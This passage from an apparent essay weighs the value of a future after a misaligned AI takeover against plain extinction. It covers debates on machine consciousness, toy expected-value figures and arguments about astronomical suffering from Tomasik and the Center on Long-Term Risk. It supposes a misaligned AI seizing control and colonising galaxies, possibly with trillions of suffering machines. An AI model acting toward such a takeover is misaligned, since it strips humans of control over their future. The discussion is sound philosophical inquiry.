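At the symposium, MacAskill estimated at least an 80 per cent chance that there would be many conscious AIs after a takeover. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, objected that AIs share no biology or evolutionary history with us. Another participant replied that octopuses seem to be conscious, although their last common ancestor with vertebrates was a simple worm. Either that worm was already conscious or consciousness evolved more than once, and both possibilities suggest that consciousness does not need a brain with our evolutionary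 history.

The disagreement about consciousness could decide the comparison. Suppose a galaxy full of conscious machines were worth 90 and one without them nothing. With an 80 per cent chance of conscious machines, a misaligned AI's galaxies would be worth 72 each on average, just below the 75.6 of plain extinction, but with a 1 per cent chance they would be worth only 0.9. Even 72 is a high estimate, because conscious machines might have dull or miserable lives. Christiano expected little value from experiences that an AI created by accident, since nothing would be trying to make them good.

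### Expansion and suffering

Experiences in a colonised galaxy could also be bad enough to make an empty one preferable. Brian Tomasik argues in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011) that colonising space is more likely to increase total suffering than to reduce it, even if human values guide the process. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) warns that humans and misaligned AIs could each cause suffering on a cosmic scale.

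An AI could cause suffering without being cruel. Pain seems to have evolved because it steers animals' behaviour effectively. If it also worked well for steering worker machines, an AI that didn't care about suffering might build trillions of machines that could feel pain. Soares's doubts about machine consciousness count against this danger as well as against Christiano's hope.

For someone who counts only suffering, the values in the example become negative. If every owner caused the same amount of suffering per galaxy, plain extinction would be the least bad of the three outcomes, because 16 per cent of the galaxies would stay empty. If aliens caused 20 units per galaxy and a misaligned AI caused 5, plain extinction would lead to 16.8 million units and misaligned expansion to only 5 million, because the AI would keep the aliens out. If the AI caused 30 units per galaxy, its expansion would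 lead to 30 million units and would be worse than plain extinction. Nobody knows which of these cases is closest to the truth, which depends on the machines' goals and on whether they can suffer.

Tomasik does not conclude that people should try to prevent expansion. Because many others care deeply about humanity's survival and its spread into space, he suggests a bargain in which people who want to reduce suffering let others pursue these goals in return for stronger safeguards. He would work on making any intergalactic future more humane rather than on ensuring that one happens.
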